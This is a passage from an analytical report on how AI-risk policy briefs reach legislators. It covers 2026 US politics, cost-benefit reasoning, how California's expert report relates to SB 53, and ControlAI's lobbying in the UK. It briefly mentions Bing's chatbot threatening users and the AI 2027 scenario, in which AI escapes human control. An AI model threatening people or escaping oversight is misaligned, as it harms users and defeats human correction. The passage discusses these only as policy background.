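Party leaders have since taken clear positions. In September 2026, after AI companies warned about the dangers of their own models, President Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Voters seem to have noticed, as Democrats had a significant advantage on AI in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a poll from the same month.

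Still, the split doesn't follow party lines neatly. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions on AI at the same event in Washington. Pairs of Republicans and Democrats have introduced bills on safety plans, federal testing and "kill switches" for advanced models. By mid-2026, state legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. Both parties showed interest in these bills, though Tech Policy Press (2026) describes a partisan split over age checks and parental supervision. Among the public, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

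Leaders' statements are a poor guide to what ordinary members privately believe, but members know what their leaders have said. So when a brief argues for or against regulating AI in general, its readers will often know that their party has already taken a position. Readers of a brief that explains how one clause would work are less likely to have an opinion already.

Legislators can also have firm opinions without knowing much. Critics quoted in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) say that politicians who don't use AI can't grasp how quickly it is changing. A legislator with firm opinions may know as little as the volunteers who ticked "don't know" in Beynon and colleagues' trial, but be much harder to persuade.

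Groups that want to find out where their readers stand shouldn't rely on the people who come to their events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Beforehand, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so there were few people to persuade. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent, so the event may have strengthened existing support.

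### Money on both sides

No registered lobbyist represented veterans in the state where Zelizer held his briefings, and most of the bills were uncontroversial. AI policy, by contrast, has well-funded groups on both sides. The main ones are super PACs, American campaign committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and investors fund Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York.

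AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. The industry side also did badly in the elections. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

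Democrats won by large margins across the country, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and their defeats don't show that voters punished them over AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's money. He thinks strong legislation on advanced AI is much more likely in 2027, though it would still need the president's signature.

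Companies don't always oppose regulation. The trade association for bail insurers helped write the Idaho bill, because the software threatened its members' business. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they support letting independent watchdogs assess how the companies develop AI. An author might welcome such allies, but they can make a brief look partisan or self-interested. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, responded to Amodei's call for legislation by saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. In the Spanish experiment, local politicians mostly ignored a finding about tourism when it came from the other political side. AI safety groups that fund campaigns can expect a similar reaction from some readers.

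### A reporting rule and a ban

The proposals in AI risk briefs range from a new reporting form to an international halt. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it and is usually less of a burden. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and the paper's example of a process rule is the requirement to print nutrition facts.

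Incident reporting rules would make companies tell the government about serious accidents, and whistleblower protections would stop them from punishing employees who report violations. Both are process rules, and neither requires a government to decide how likely a catastrophe is. Incident reporting could also build on the database of incidents that the US cybersecurity agency already runs under a 2022 law. The American cities in DellaVigna and colleagues' study adopted most of the changes to messages they already sent, but few of the new messages. A brief is therefore closer to the successful cases if it proposes adding AI incidents to an existing system and specifies who must report what to whom.

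Licensing, under which developers would need official approval for their most powerful models, is much more demanding. It needs a new law, staff who can judge the models and a standard to judge them by. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would go further. Governments would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence and find a way to detect secret projects. Sanders has called for such a ban and for a pause on advanced AI. Johnson rejects any moratorium because he thinks the United States would lose its lead over China. Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thinks that is unlikely.

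No single official can adopt either policy, so a brief proposing one can't work the way the session for Brazilian mayors did. It might supply wording for a bill or change how legislators think about the problem, but the experiments with mayors and city governments give little reason to expect it to lead to a ban.

One problem with cheap proposals is that opponents may see them as the start of something larger. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt them. Illinois shows why opponents might still worry. In 2019, with support from both parties, its legislature required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, it also required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a group of Republicans voted against the change.

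A small rule may also achieve little or do harm. One Illinois Democrat argued that merely notifying applicants might give employers cover to use AI but not prevent discrimination. A legislature can also reverse a rule it has adopted. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then weakened it in 2026 under pressure from its Democratic governor, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the evidence on AI risk can show

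The Brazilian mayors heard the results of randomised trials of the policy they were considering. A brief on AI risk cannot cite comparable trials. It has to support two claims, that a danger exists and that the proposed policy would reduce it, and most of the evidence is about the danger.

Some harms from AI, such as voice-cloning scams, are already well documented. For the largest risks, authors rely on three kinds of evidence: tests, forecasts and expert judgement. Tests can show what a model does under particular conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or how much damage would follow. Forecasts extend past trends or describe scenarios, and nobody can check the distant ones yet. Experts can draw on everything they know, but they disagree a great deal about AI. None of this evidence shows whether a licensing system would prevent an accident.

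An official may not need to settle the probability, though. By a simple cost-benefit test, a policy is worthwhile if the damage it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × damage > cost of the policy

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which the policy breaks even:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × damage)

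Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The other figures here are also invented:

| | Incident reporting | Pause on advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 50% |
| Break-even probability | 0.5% | 10% |

An official who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance and a colleague who thinks it has an 8 per cent chance should both support the reporting rule and oppose the pause. Their disagreement would matter to these decisions if one of them thought the chance was 20 per cent.

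The break-even test is weakest on the share of the risk a policy would remove, which nobody has measured. If incident reporting removed only 0.01 per cent of the risk, its break-even probability would be 50 per cent. The test also stops being useful if the damage is human extinction, because a large enough figure for damage can justify almost any policy. Brief writers tend to argue at length about how likely a catastrophe is, but in many cases they would help an official more by explaining how the proposal would prevent one.

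### How much evidence should come before regulation

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe harms from advanced AI, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued the same year that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt policies that commit them heavily. In the meantime, governments can encourage companies to test models before release, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor harms after release. They can also agree in advance which findings would lead to which rules, so that people who disagree about the future can still settle on a plan.

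Casper and colleagues think that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some failures also come without much warning. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Even a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each launch would get through nine launches 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹ = 0.39), so a short record of success is weak evidence of safety.

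They also point out that opponents of regulating tobacco and fossil fuels called for more research for years, which helped delay action. This is a good reason to ask people who demand more evidence what they would accept as enough, but not to dismiss the demand, because people also call for more evidence when a claim is weak.

Acting early on weak evidence also has drawbacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to openly available models, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that never happens. The last is especially hard to count. Critics quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) would postpone rules aimed at existential risk until regulators know more, because they think such rules would hold back an extremely beneficial technology. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025)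 argues that some proposals commit a "free lunch" fallacy by comparing an imperfect world to an ideal one and ignoring what would be lost in getting there.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in tightly connected systems, the damage from delay can grow exponentially while the cost of early action grows only linearly. If the damage from a problem doubled every year, waiting five years would make it 32 times as large, whereas five years of precautions at a constant price would cost five times as much as one year. This argument works if AI harms would spread like an epidemic, but people disagree about whether they would. The losses from early action can also compound, for example if a rule keeps out a start-up whose work others would have built on.

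The two sides are closer on process rules than their dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, since reports and outside tests produce the missing evidence. That is a strong argument for incident reporting, but they are too quick to call the downside of some process rules "practically negligible". They themselves note that companies avoid writing down dangers when the records could be used against them in court. A badly designed duty to report could likewise discourage companies from looking for problems.

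### Writing down a disputed probability

A brief that mentions the chance of catastrophe can express it as a numerical range or in words such as "unlikely". In experiments with officials, Vivalt and Coville's participants responded more to sample sizes than to confidence intervals, and Dodson and colleagues' risk graphics did no better overall than plain language. Neither experiment compared numerical ranges with words, so the results don't show which form officials would understand better, or whether either would make them trust the author less.

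Imagine that 200 AI researchers answer a survey about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. The middle answer is 5 per cent, and half of the answers fall between 1 and 15 per cent. A brief could report this in three ways:

- **A single figure:** "There is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050."
- **A range with its source:** "Half of the 200 AI researchers who answered a survey put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 between 1 and 15 per cent. These are personal judgements, with no past record to check them against."
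- **A statement of who disagrees:** "AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe by 2050. Some think it a serious possibility. Others think it very unlikely, or that nobody can give a meaningful number."

The single figure is the easiest to remember and the most misleading, because it looks like a measurement, such as a flood risk calculated from a century of rainfall records. An opponent can also easily attack it by finding one respected researcher who answered 0.1 per cent.

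The range is more honest, but readers may still mistake it for a margin of error. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then:

14 ÷ √200 = about 1 percentage point

The survey's sample size indicates how precisely it measured the average opinion of researchers like these, but not how close that opinion is to the truth. The researchers have read many of the same arguments, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, and surveying 2,000 of them wouldn't fix that. Sample size helps officials judge a trial, but it could make them overconfident in a survey like this one.

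Stating who disagrees avoids false precision, but it doesn't show how many people are on each side. A reader could conclude that researchers are evenly divided, or that the question is too uncertain to bother with. Naming the people who disagree would help her judge their expertise and interests, though a name she associates with the other party could put her off.

The best option is probably to give the range, add that some experts reject any number, and explain how the disagreement affects the decision. With the invented costs above, a researcher who answered 1 per cent and one who answered 15 per cent could both support incident reporting. Anyone writing a brief for a pause would have to admit that the first researcher would oppose the pause.

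### Briefs that ought to fail

So far, a brief that persuades has counted as a success. But some sceptics think many claims about AI risk are too weak to deserve acceptance. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, officials are sensible to ignore the 5 per cent figure.

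According to *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), the number of papers published each year in computer and information science rose by 72 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while conferences and journals still did little to check whether results held up. Policymakers therefore struggle to tell sound AI research from noise, and companies can take advantage of the confusion. As a warning, *Reproducibility* describes a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Supporters of austerity cited it widely before other economists found errors in its calculations. Many governments that cut spending may have wanted to do so anyway, but the paper gave them a stronger argument than the data justified.

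AI risk briefs could do the same. Tran and colleagues found that people who comment on AI policy often cite preprints, so many of the claims they cite reach officials before peer review. Nobody has tested whether the halo effect around large results also applies to very large risks. If it did, the most alarming briefs would get more trust than they deserved.

The lack of a track record, which sceptics cite, means that nobody knows the probability well, not that it is low. Officials who refuse to estimate it still have to decide whether to act. A finding that several teams have reproduced in tests of a model deserves more weight than a forecast of when AI will escape human control, even if both appear in the same brief.

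Before sending a brief, an author can ask a well-informed sceptic to mark the claims he rejects, then check whether the recommendation still makes sense without them. If it does, as may well be the case for a proposal for incident reporting, she can leave the disputed claims out. A proposal for a ban probably depends on them, so the brief has to present them openly and give the sceptic's reasons for rejecting them.

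## AI reports credited with changing policy

Claims that a major report on AI risk changed policy rest on single cases, because no experiment has randomly withheld such a report from a government. The best-documented case is SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that California adopted in September 2025. About three months earlier, a group of experts convened at the governor's request had published a report on how to regulate these models. The governor and the bill's author both said that the law built on the report, but it is harder to establish whether the law would have been different without it.

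### How to judge a single case

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations of a single event. Researchers reconstruct how a decision came about, step by step, and ask which explanation fits the evidence best. Four checks are useful for reports:

- Did the report come out before the part of the decision it supposedly changed?
- Does the decision repeat the report's wording or its specific proposals?
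- What do the people involved say about it, and what do they gain by saying it?
- What else could have produced the same decision?

The order of events is mainly useful for ruling influence out. A clause that was in the bill before the report existed can't have come from the report, but a clause added afterward may have had another source. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass it but passing proves little. A false explanation would hardly ever pass a smoking-gun test, such as finding an email in which a legislator's aide says she added a clause because of page 35 of the report.

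Bayes' rule, which describes how a reader should respond to a study, also shows how much a piece of evidence should count here:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the report mattered ÷ chance of it if the report didn't)

Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a report did or didn't matter. With some invented chances, the results are:

| Evidence | Chance if the report mattered | Chance if it didn't | New probability that it mattered |
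| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bill repeats the report's wording | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| An aide's email credits the report with a clause | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| No such email turns up | 80% | 99% | 45% |

The copied wording is weak evidence of influence in this example, because a legislator who needs the governor's signature has good reason to quote the governor's own experts, whatever he thinks of them. The missing email is weak evidence against influence, since such emails rarely become public.

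### The California report and SB 53

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a report.

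Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out the group's eight principles. They stated that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. Meanwhile Wiener was already working on a new one:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a statement of intent |
| 27 February | He amends it for the first time |
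| 18 March | The expert group publishes a draft report |
| 8 April | A Senate committee considers SB 53, which covers only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster |
| 17 June | The group publishes its final report |
| 8 July | SB 53 now also requires safety plans, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents |
| 5 September | Wiener narrows the bill |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

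The order of events is consistent with the report having influenced the bill. The January version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was written before the group had any findings, but it promised safeguards that might include them. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill, which disappointed some safety advocates because it had no reporting or auditing requirements. When the draft report came out, Wiener told CalMatters (2025) that his office was considering which recommendations to add. Three weeks after the final report, the bill contained the larger requirements.

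The same dates also show that Wiener had decided to legislate before he saw any advice. He may have kept the bill small in the spring because he was waiting for the report to give him political cover. If so, the report influenced the bill's timing more than its content.

### Copied sentences and older ideas

The law opens with a list of findings, and several of them repeat the report's principles almost word for word, as a comparison with the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. Both documents, for example, have the same sentence about how policymakers can "align incentives" to protect consumers and reward good safety practices. So whoever drafted the findings used the report. But findings don't oblige companies to do anything, and the provisions that do are mostly older than the report:

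| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | California report | SB 53 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public safety plans | Yes | Recommends openness about safety practices | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | Yes, within 72 hours | Recommends them, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Yes, normally within 15 days, and the public can report too |
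| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Recommends it and discusses covering contractors | Yes, but only for employees who work on serious risks |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Recommends outside evaluation and legal protection for evaluators | Developers only disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Updating who is covered | By a new state board | Recommends a way to do it | A state department advises the legislature each year |
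| Public computing cluster | Yes | No recommendation | Yes, a plan for one |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No recommendation | No |

SB 1047 already contained nearly everything that the report recommended and the law adopted. In March, Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, welcomed the draft report for including "key provisions" of the vetoed bill, naming auditing and whistleblower protections (Encode, 2025). The computing cluster is even clearer evidence that the law came from SB 1047, because it is in both of Wiener's bills, while Bommasani and colleagues treated comments on public funding for AI research as outside their scope.

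The provision most likely to have come from the report lets members of the public report incidents. Legislative staff compared the bill with the report point by point in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. They wrote that the bill "strongly incorporates" the advice to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Their summary of SB 1047 lists nothing similar, which suggests that the report made a real, though small, contribution.

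The committee also used the report to justify a change that the report only partly supports. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using computing power alone to decide which developers to cover. In response, Wiener agreed to cover only developers that also had more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure that Anthropic had recently proposed. But the report generally advises against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build powerful models. It says a revenue threshold may suit a law meant to protect start-ups, which was the committee's aim. Someone who only counted citations would credit the report with this change and miss Anthropic's proposal.

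The report's advice and opponents' concerns could explain another change equally well. In September Wiener limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The report had recommended starting with a narrow definition, so the final text matches its advice. But the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among the changes that Wiener made "to address opposition concerns".

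### Who credits the report, and why

Wiener said he wrote the bill to align with the group's findings, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A release from his office, *What They Are Saying*, went further and described the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. The California Governor's Office also said that the law built on the report, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

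Newsom and Wiener both had reasons to give the report credit. Newsom had to explain why he was signing a bill by the senator whose previous bill he had vetoed, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes could have taken credit for the law, but they wrote more cautiously that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

At a hearing, Adam Billen of Encode credited experts, industry and academics, and the governor's group in particular, for the consensus around the bill, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. But he said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

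Outsiders can't see most of those negotiations. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press article, reports that Wiener, asked to explain the late amendments, said he couldn't recall the details. His spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. When the reporters requested records, the Senate Rules Committee gave them only letters that organisations had sent to other committees. If direct evidence of influence exists in this case, it is probably in messages the public hasn't seen.

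### What else could explain the law

The most serious rival explanation is that Newsom would have signed any bill that asked much less of companies. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that SB 1047 had been the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists. Wiener could work out from the veto what to remove. SB 53 does not ban the release of risky models, require a shutdown capability or create a new state board, and its largest fine is $1 million.

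SB 53's lighter burden on companies explains Newsom's change of mind better than new evidence about which models are dangerous. When he vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold, and its main requirements apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. If his objection to SB 1047 had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

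The main ideas were also available elsewhere. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours and whistleblower protections, although the state's governor hadn't commissioned a report like California's. Several AI companies had started to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law that made them compulsory required little that was new. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote.

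So the report probably didn't supply most of the law's content. It more plausibly affected when the law passed and whether Newsom signed it. He had publicly tied new rules to his experts' work, and signing SB 53 would have been awkward if they had concluded that California needed no new rules. Li's role probably helped too. She had publicly criticised SB 1047, so when her group endorsed several of its ideas, opponents couldn't easily dismiss the report as the work of the bill's supporters. The public record doesn't show whether Newsom would have signed a similar bill in 2025 without the report.

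### The advice that California dropped

Outside checks are the clearest example of advice that the state rejected. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers can't fully understand the risks of their own models. They also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, whom companies can currently ban from a service for testing it, and better ways to report what those researchers find.

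In July the Assembly committee noted that SB 53 lacked independent audits, which it considered a key element of the report. Wiener agreed to require yearly audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. This went beyond the report, which had recommended outside evaluation but had not specified mandatory yearly audits. The requirement had been removed by September, which the committee attributed to the opposition. The final law also didn't give independent researchers legal protection.

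The law's wording reflects this. The report names "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments for transparency. The corresponding finding in the law is almost identical, but it leaves out third-party evaluations. It also leaves out the report's motto, "trust but verify".

Whistleblower protection followed a similar course. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that covering more people, such as contractors, would make companies more accountable but cost them more. The July bill protected contractors, but the final law excludes them and most ordinary employees.

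The governor had asked for the report, its authors were prominent, the bill's author praised it, and a committee used it as a checklist. The recommendations that companies resisted most still failed, which is consistent with the experiments in which evidence had the most effect where opposition was weak.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also asked for the International AI Safety Report, though not to settle a particular decision. They agreed on it at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Bommasani and colleagues describe the first full edition, from January 2025, as the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A second edition followed in February 2026.

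The report reviews the science on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might reduce the risks. It doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. Its influence is also harder to trace, because it has no proposals to compare with a law.

Documents nevertheless link the first edition to SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's capabilities and risks directly on it, including its distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams, and harms with growing but unclear evidence. The second group included effects on jobs, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener quoted the part about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in his statement supporting the bill, and it appears almost unchanged in the law's findings, without the effects on jobs.

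The same phrase can be traced through four documents, which is unusually good evidence that a government used the International AI Safety Report, but much weaker evidence that the report changed anything. SB 1047 had dealt with much the same dangers in 2024, before the report's first full edition came out. Bengio was also one of the experts who reviewed the draft California report, so his views could have reached it that way.

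The Assembly committee also quoted the report's passage on what it calls the "evidence dilemma", which is that governments may adopt useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait. The passage gives both sides of the dispute over how much evidence should come before regulation, but the committee, in its analysis of a regulatory bill, introduced it as a response to critics who thought there was too little evidence to regulate.

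The 2026 edition came out after Newsom had signed SB 53, so it can't have influenced that law. Crediting it with a later decision would require the same kind of evidence, and preferably an official who could say what the government had planned before reading it.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025, though nobody in government had asked for it. It is a story about the next few years, in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until their systems far surpass people. In one ending, the United States and China race each other, and humanity loses control and dies out. In the other, the leading American company slows down.

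The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and that he worried about such things. Few people who write unsolicited reports learn that someone so senior has read their work. But when Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

His answer shows that the scenario reached him and that he had thought about the subject, but not that he changed his mind. He didn't attribute any decision to the scenario in the interview. At a summit in Paris that February, before AI 2027 came out, he had said that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which racing leads to disaster.

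Vance read AI 2027, but so far no one can tie a decision to it. He may have argued for something in private because of it, or the scenario may affect how he responds to a future accident. Both would be real effects, but there is no public evidence of either.

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 also cites the scenario, in a footnote on how soon AI might match people at nearly all mental tasks. Nothing in the bill depended on when that would happen, and the same paragraph cites sceptics. A database of policy documents would still count this as a citation in a legislature's analysis of a landmark law.

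### When governments ask for advice

These cases suggest that action is more likely to follow a commissioned report, but that is partly because governments commission reports on issues they already intend to deal with. Newsom, for example, had said in his veto message that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Suppose that governments receive 100 commissioned reports and 100 unsolicited ones, and that either kind of report causes ten governments to act that otherwise wouldn't have. These numbers are invented:

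| | Commissioned | Unsolicited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments that would have acted anyway | 60 | 5 |
| Governments that act after the report | 70 | 15 |
| Share of those actions that the report caused | 1 in 7 | 2 in 3 |

The commissioned reports look almost five times as successful as the unsolicited ones, although both have exactly the same effect. A government that acts after a commissioned report would usually have acted anyway. Governments act less often after an unsolicited report, but when they do, the report is more likely to be the cause.

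The effects probably aren't equal, because someone has to respond to a commissioned report, and a bill may be waiting for it. The International AI Safety Report was commissioned, but no bill was waiting for it, and its clearest effect in California came through another report that did have a bill waiting. A commission also limits a report, because the government chooses the authors and the question. Bommasani and colleagues left out AI's effects on work and on the environment because they kept to what they understood Newsom to have asked for.

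Unsolicited advice can matter earlier, when a politician is deciding which subjects to take up. Wiener told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that people he trusted, some of whom worked at AI companies, played a part in his decision to take up AI a few years earlier. Without them, there might have been no SB 1047 to veto, and Newsom might never have asked for a report.

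## Campaigns that brief legislators on AI risk in person

Scott Wiener took up AI partly because people he trusted talked to him about it. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, is trying to have similar conversations with hundreds of legislators, many of whom know little about the subject. In Britain, it began with no contacts in Parliament. Within two years, the House of Lords had held two debates that touched on superintelligence, and an MP had proposed an amendment and a bill that ControlAI helped to write. The government rejected both proposals but has since drafted its own AI rules.

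### Briefings and signatures

ControlAI's staff contact legislators without an introduction, offer to brief them on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and then ask them to sign a public statement. García Martínez, who leads this work, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She held 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. A legislator attended 126 of them, and only legislators' staff attended the other 14. Of the 140, 42 per cent were with MPs, 35 per cent with peers (members of the House of Lords) and 22 per cent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

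The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It doesn't mention a ban.

By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. About three staff worked on the campaign in the British legislatures. Of the signatories, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and 32 were in the other three legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after their meeting. Those figures suggest that many signatures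 didn't come from a briefing:

160 meetings × 48.5 per cent = about 78 signatures

That leaves about 47 people who signed some other way, such as by email or before their meeting. The split is rough, because the number of meetings is a minimum and some were with people who had already signed. Emails from constituents probably produced only five to ten signatures.

### How support spread

García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to be first. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as she held more briefings. After that, supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. She says the message now spreads "faster and faster".

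It is plausible that legislators persuaded each other, since Zelizer found that briefings affected office-mates who hadn't received them. But the published totals don't show faster growth. They come from García Martínez, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti (2026), lgonza, and Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

| Date | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
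| December 2025 | Over 100 |
| January 2026 | Over 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 |

ControlAI collected the first 100 legislators' signatures in about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 took about five months, or five a month. The pace may have slowed because the keenest legislators signed first. ControlAI had also begun to press for a ban, so its staff may have spent less time collecting signatures. Support could still have spread in ways not counted in the totals, such as speeches and questions in committees.

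Halfway through one briefing, a legislator interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now mentions the available next steps early in the conversation. She also advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a proposal they can't give up, and to concede the rest.

When she first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but over 100 people signed it. They misjudged what legislators would do, as did the American state legislators who asked for concise research and then didn't open it. The wording may have helped. The statement reports that eminent people have called preventing extinction a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them.

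She noticed little difference between the parties. It mattered more whether a legislator had studied computer science, had worked on problems such as the environment, or had a child who worked in technology. The similarity between the parties is encouraging because American party leaders have split on AI risk, but legislators who thought the idea was absurd probably didn't accept the invitation.

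### What the sign-up rate can show

ControlAI has no control group, so its sign-up rate of nearly one in two doesn't show how much its briefings changed, even though it sounds much better than anything in the experiments. Zelizer's experiment did have a control group, which showed that most of the cosponsorship that followed his briefings would have happened anyway.

ControlAI wrote this statement, so nobody would have signed it without the campaign. The campaign's effect is better judged by comparing what these legislators thought, said and did about AI with what they would have thought, said and done otherwise. Some may have held these views for years. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban. The peer also described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book, according to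 Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). A briefing could still give someone like that a reason to speak, but it wouldn't be the source of their concern.

The legislators also chose to attend the meetings, and someone who agrees to meet strangers about human extinction is probably already curious or worried. Two people from ControlAI usually sat across the table from them, which makes it harder to refuse to sign the statement. For members of the governing party, signing only meant asking the government to do what it had promised.

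The 48.5 per cent also leaves out everyone who declined a meeting. Miotti writes that ControlAI started by contacting all British lawmakers. The Commons and Lords together have roughly 1,400 members, so at Westminster:

93 signatories ÷ 1,400 members = about 6.6 per cent

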